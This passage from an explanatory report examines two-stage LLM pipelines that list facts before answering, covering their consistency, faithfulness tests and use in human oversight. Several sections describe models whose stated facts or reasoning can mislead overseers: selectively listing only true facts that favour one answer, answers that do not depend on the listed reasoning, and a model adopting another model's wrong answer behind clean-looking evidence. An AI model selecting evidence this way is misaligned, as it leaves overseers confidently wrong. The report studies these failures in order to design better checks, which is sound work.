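A second call that doesn't raise accuracy could still be worthwhile if it made answers more consistent or easier to check. A developer can easily make answers more consistent by storing one fact list and giving it to the answering model on every run. This removes a source of variation but doesn't improve the list.

### Reusing one list

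Suppose the listing model writes one of two lists for a yes-or-no question. It writes list A 70 per cent of the time, and the answering model is then right 95 per cent of the time. It writes list B the other 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because it gets a key fact wrong, and the answering model is then right only 10 per cent of the time. Expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695.

If every run starts with a new list, each run is right with a probability of 0.695. Two runs agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

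0.695² + 0.305² ≈ 0.58

If the pipeline draws one list and reuses it, two runs agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 of the time with list 1, and 0.10² + 0.90² = 0.82 of the time with list 2. The average is

0.7 × 0.905 + 0.3 × 0.82 ≈ 0.88

Agreement rises from about 58 to 88 per cent, while expected accuracy stays at 69.5 per cent. A user who stores list 2 will get the same wrong answer on about nine runs in ten, and may take this agreement as a sign that the answer is right.

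For any yes-or-no question, reusing a list raises agreement between repeated answers by twice the variance of the answering model's accuracy across the possible lists. Here the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.85² ≈ 0.15, so agreement rises by about 0.30. If every list led to the right answer equally often, reusing one would not change agreement.

A pipeline that writes a new list each time gets no such benefit. How consistently it answers a yes-or-no question depends only on how often it is right, so a pipeline and a single call that are both right 69.5 per cent of the time are equally consistent. The pipeline is more consistent than a single call only if its accuracy on that question is further from 50 per cent, in either direction.

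Storing a list makes more sense if someone checks it first. If the checker replaces list 2 with list 1, accuracy rises to 95 per cent and agreement to 90.5 per cent, and the checker has to do the work only once.

### How much the first stage varies

In practice, a listing stage can produce very different lists from the same input. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) describes a pipeline that extracts relations between healthcare organisations and software from web pages. Three runs of the same extraction on one page found 1, 39 and 2 relations. To cope with this variation, the pipeline makes five calls for each relation and takes a vote on each criterion. When its developers compare prompts, they keep the pages and candidate relations fixed so that variation in extraction can't affect the comparison.

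Consistency also depends on the kind of fact requested. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about one scientific paper eight times, with a new context each time. The average similarity between runs was 0.664, where 1 means identical. It was 0.750 for questions about which data and sources the paper used, and lower for questions that asked for explanations. Similarity also falls when the model words the same fact differently, so these figures probably overstate how much the content varied.

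Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 for the main themes in 1,000 customer-support records, ten times for each of three questions. In one design, a single call read all the records. In another, ten calls each summarised 100 records and a final call combined the summaries, much like a facts-only pipeline with ten listing models. In the third, an agent looked up stored categories that an earlier process had assigned to the records.

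They measured theme churn, the share of themes that don't match between two runs. If the runs return K₁ and K₂ themes and M of them match, churn is

1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

Two runs that each return five themes, with two in common, have a churn of 0.6.

| Design | Reasons for feedback | Pain points | Feature requests | Average churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 0.756 | 0.719 | 0.820 | 0.765 |
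| Ten summaries, then a final call | 0.689 | 0.904 | 0.931 | 0.841 |
| Stored categories | 0.000 | 0.185 | 0.126 | 0.104 |

Adding a fresh first stage didn't make the answers more consistent. It made answers about feature requests clearly less consistent, and the differences on the other two questions could be due to chance. Storing the categories had a much larger effect. When the same theme appeared in two runs with stored categories, both runs always reported the same number of records for it, while the counts in the other two designs differed by about a quarter on average.

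Some of the advantage arises because Bagal and colleagues matched themes by the similarity of their names, and stored categories keep their names from run to run. When they varied how strict the matching was on the same 1,000 records, churn ranged from 0.439 to 0.814 for single calls to another model, Claude Fable 5, but stayed at 0.148 with stored categories. Naming therefore explains only part of the gap. The stored categories also came from one earlier run, and rebuilding them might produce different ones. Bagal and colleagues point out that they measured stability, not correctness, since a system can repeat the same wrong answer.

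Storing the first stage's output can't remove all the variation. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) took a working system that searches product documentation and then answers from what it finds, and ran it ten times on each of 739 questions. It found the right page in at least one run for 69.4 per cent of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9 per cent.

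A model judge rated about 24 per cent of the pairs of answers to the same question as not equivalent. In 43.9 per cent of those pairs, the two runs first differed in their searches. In another 18.0 per cent, the searches and other steps matched and only the final answer differed, including 185 pairs whose answers directly contradicted each other. Making the earlier steps identical would leave at least that 18 per cent, and probably more, because runs with different searches might also have diverged when writing the answer. The figures don't prove that the different searches caused the different answers, since Gupta and colleagues didn't report how often runs with different searches reached equivalent answers.

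### Rewording the question

Tran and Kiela tested two kinds of rewording on the MuSiQue questions, with both a single call and their sequential pipeline. In the light version, a program swapped common phrases, such as "established" for "founded". In the full version, Gemini-2.5-Flash rewrote each question completely while keeping its meaning. The table gives the change in accuracy from the original wording, in percentage points.

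| Model and thinking-token budget | One call, light | Pipeline, light | One call, full | Pipeline, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, 1,000 | −1.1 | −0.5 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, 2,000 | −0.7 | −2.5 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, 1,000 | −0.5 | −0.9 | +2.7 | +2.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, 2,000 | −0.5 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +2.1 |

The paper's discussion makes the pipeline look more fragile than this because it compares scores from different token budgets. It compares a fall from 22.9 to 20.4 per cent for Qwen3's pipeline with a fall from 26.0 to 24.9 for its single call, but the pipeline's lower score comes from the 2,000-token budget and the single call's from the 1,000-token budget. At 1,000 tokens, the pipeline's score fell only to 22.4 per cent. Averaged over the four rows, light rewording lowered the single call's score by 0.7 points and the pipeline's by 0.8, and full rewording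 raised both by slightly more than a point.

Tran and Kiela suspect that full rewording helped because the models had partly memorised the original questions. Gemini may also have made the questions clearer.

However, accuracy can stay the same even when rewording the questions changes many of the answers. If rewording turned 100 right answers into wrong ones and 100 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy wouldn't change. A proper test of consistency would compare the answers question by question, and it would use a fact list, which Tran and Kiela's pipeline doesn't have. A stored list should make answers more consistent because the facts would stay the same when the user rewords the question, although the answering model would usually still see the new wording.

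### Testing whether an answer depends on its list

An overseer, meaning a person or model that checks a system's answers, may read a fact list to decide whether to trust the answer. This works only if the answer depends on the list. In the magnifying-glass example from Yu and colleagues, it apparently depended on one minor item and not on the facts that mattered most. Three tests can help to find out:

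- **Delete a fact.** If the answer rests on that fact, it should change, or at least change more often.
- **Replace a fact with a false one that implies a different answer.** If the list gives a contract's notice period as 30 days, the tester changes it to 60 and asks when the contract ends. The date should move by 30 days. This test is more informative than deletion because it predicts what the new answer should be.
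- **Give the list and the question to a different model.** If the second model reaches another answer, the list may not be enough to settle the question.

The first two tests need a comparison with reruns on the unedited list. With the invented lists used earlier, two runs on the same list would disagree 9.5 per cent of the time for list 1 and 18 per cent for list 2. Changes after an edit are evidence that the answer depends on the list only if they occur more often than that.

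Tests that edit the listed facts also need control edits. Meaningless filler can raise accuracy, so a tester who deletes several facts should replace them with neutral text of the same length. Changing an unimportant fact as well would show whether any edit has the same effect.

Even a well-controlled deletion test can fail to show that an answer depends on a listed fact. In the Nepal experiment, deleting the fact that named the tenth king didn't stop the model from naming him, because the rest of the list was enough to identify him. Several facts can support the same answer, so a tester may need to remove them together. Agreement from a different model is also ambiguous, because that model may have known the answer already.

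These problems are smaller when the facts concern something neither model could have learned in training, such as a private contract. If the answering model sees only the question and the list, it has no other source for the details. A facts-only design therefore guarantees some dependence on the list, but it also makes omissions more dangerous.

### What splitting a question does to faithfulness

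In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues used tests of this kind to compare three ways of reasoning. The baseline was chain of thought. In an intermediate version, the model wrote subquestions and answered them in one context. In the fully split version, it answered each subquestion in a separate context and could revise the remaining ones as answers came in. A final call then received the original question with the answers. For example, when asked whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model wrote one question about each band's founding date, and the final call received the answers 1996 and 2004.

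The researchers had the same model rewrite one step of the reasoning with an error in it and continue from there, then checked whether the final answer changed. In another test, they cut the reasoning short at each step to find out how much of it the model needed to reach its usual answer. They also added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
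|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means more dependence) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Writing the reasoning as subquestions and answers produced most of the increase in sensitivity to planted mistakes and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by another 3.8 points, but it produced nearly all of the gain on the truncation test and all of the gain in resistance to the user's suggestion. With both changes, accuracy was still 2.1 points higher than when the model answered directly after seeing worked examples.

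A fact list wouldn't automatically protect against suggestions in the same way. The contexts used to answer the subquestions contained only those subquestions, so the user's suggestion couldn't directly influence the answers. A listing model normally receives the whole request, including any answer the user hints at, and may choose facts that support that answer. To get the same protection, a developer would have to remove the hint before the first call.

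The split also created problems. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes repeated them without fixing them. Occasionally the subanswers supported more than one option, and the model still gave the right one without giving a reason.

Faithfulness and robustness also conflict. An answer that changes after a planted mistake shows that the model used the reasoning, but it also shows that the error propagated. In von Recum and colleagues' study, models openly corrected false mathematical facts and reached the right answer. Under the planted-mistake test, those unchanged answers would have counted as evidence that the models had ignored their reasoning. Testers of current reasoning models therefore need to read the text after the mistake as well as compare the answers.

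The grounds that recent models give for their answers can still mislead. In many of the failures that Gong and colleagues recorded, the model had adopted another model's wrong answer, but an overseer who checked only the cited evidence would have found nothing wrong.

### How a list of true facts can mislead

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a building contractor is reliable. The contractor has finished 12 projects, six on time and six late. The fact list describes five projects that finished on time, and every statement in it is true.

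If someone had picked those five projects at random, the chance that all five were on time would be

C(6, 5) / C(12, 5) = 6 / 792 ≈ 0.8 per cent

How much the listed facts prove depends on how the listing model chose them, which the list doesn't show. Suppose the model lists five projects that a contractor finished on time. An overseer who assumes the model picked them at random will conclude that the contractor must have finished well over half of its projects on time. But if the model looked only for punctual projects, it would write the same kind of list for a contractor with six of them as for one with 12, and the list would show only that at least five were on time.

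This can happen without an intention to deceive. If answer leakage has led the listing model towards "reliable", it may treat the punctual projects as the relevant ones. An overseer who checks the five statements against the records will find that all of them are true, and may become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The best protection against selective listing is a fixed rule for which facts to include. An instruction to list every project from the past five years leaves the model less freedom than an instruction to list relevant facts, and the overseer can count the projects to see whether any are missing. If no such rule is possible, a second instance of the model could list the facts against the likely answer. The overseer could then compare the two lists, though this won't reveal anything that both instances overlooked.

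### How people judge answers when they have evidence

People may also be one-sided when they choose evidence themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Confirmation bias* with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers first estimated the probability of each option. They then read an answer with supporting arguments from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

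Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a question about translating "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, one suggestion was to look up the only word that differed between the two options. This group was right 73 per cent of the time and the other group 74 per cent. Accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75 per cent. Experts judged that only about 40 per cent of the research questions were likely to be useful, so better guidance might have helped more.

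After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A person who finds that one of the model's supporting claims is true may conclude too quickly that its answer is also true. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so the research helped somewhat. Misleading web pages may also have caused some of the rise, since they could have persuaded even someone who had never seen GPT-4's answer.

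Ten other people did the research without any AI answer and averaged 73 per cent. Two of them scored 89.6 and 87.5 per cent, higher than anyone in the main experiment, but two others scored 50.0 and 58.3 per cent. The group is too small to show that hiding the answer helps.

Showing both sides had mixed results. In an earlier study by the same team, 192 people each consulted a GPT-3.5 model on four questions, and half of them first read its arguments for both options. This didn't significantly raise overall accuracy, but it helped when the model's answer was wrong. It also made people's probability estimates less accurate overall, probably because they became more doubtful of the model's right answers too, and the model was right three times out of four.

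Recchia and colleagues found that having a model check a list of facts before giving a verdict was no more accurate than asking a model directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each question and its own answer into a list of short factual statements. A search-based checker marked the statements as supported, unsupported or irrelevant, and Claude used the results to give a final verdict. The facts came partly from Claude's first answer, so the list may have been one-sided, and checking its items couldn't correct that. The people in the study never saw these lists, so the result doesn't show how a human overseer would use them.

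*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question more directly, with a method that uses a single call. The model repeats the question with its key facts highlighted, then answers with matching highlights where it uses those facts. With Gemini-1.5-Flash, now long out of date, this made answers more consistent on all five tasks tested. On a set of logic puzzles, the share of questions with the same answer in all five runs rose from 51.2 to 62.4 per cent. The method also made answers more accurate, which would by itself raise agreement between runs.

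The highlights cut the average time people took to check an answer from 62 to 47 seconds and helped them recognise right answers, but made them more likely to believe wrong ones. The average accuracy of people's verdicts can rise despite this problem. In an invented example, a model is right 90 per cent of the time, and a fact list makes people 5 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer and 10 points more likely to accept a wrong one. Their verdicts would be right 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 percentage points more often, but they would miss more of the model's errors, which an overseer is there to catch.

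### The list as an aid to oversight

One advantage of a two-stage pipeline for oversight is that it produces the list before the answer. An overseer can read the list, reach a conclusion and only then look at the answer. Recchia and colleagues mention delaying a system's prediction as a proposed remedy for confirmation bias, although everyone in their main experiment saw the model's answer before doing any research. A chain of thought is harder to use this way because it often contains candidate answers.

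If one fact looks doubtful, the overseer can also remove it and rerun just the second call, which is short, to see whether the answer changes. With a single call, the model would have to produce its reasoning again, and other parts of that reasoning might change too.

The design can hide how the listing model selects facts. The list contains the facts the model chose, but not the ones it rejected or its reasons. A chain of thought may include some of that information. To avoid losing it, developers can save the listing model's reasoning, where the provider makes it available, and show it to the overseer but not to the answering model.

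Gathering more material doesn't guarantee that it will support the answer, either. In Gupta and colleagues' study, the system that planned its own searches scored 97.0 per cent for completeness, against 74.4 per cent for a simpler version that searched only once. But the retrieved documents supported only 82.9 per cent of the planning system's claims, compared with 95.7 per cent of the simpler version's. GPT-4o made these judgements, and nobody compared them with human ones. If they are right, an overseer would have had more claims to check, and a larger share of them would have been unsupported.

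A fact list is probably most useful to an overseer when the facts come from a supplied text. If the list is drawn from a contract, for example, the overseer can search the contract for an exception that the list leaves out. When a model recalls the facts from memory, the overseer has no such text to search and can't easily tell when to stop looking for missing facts.
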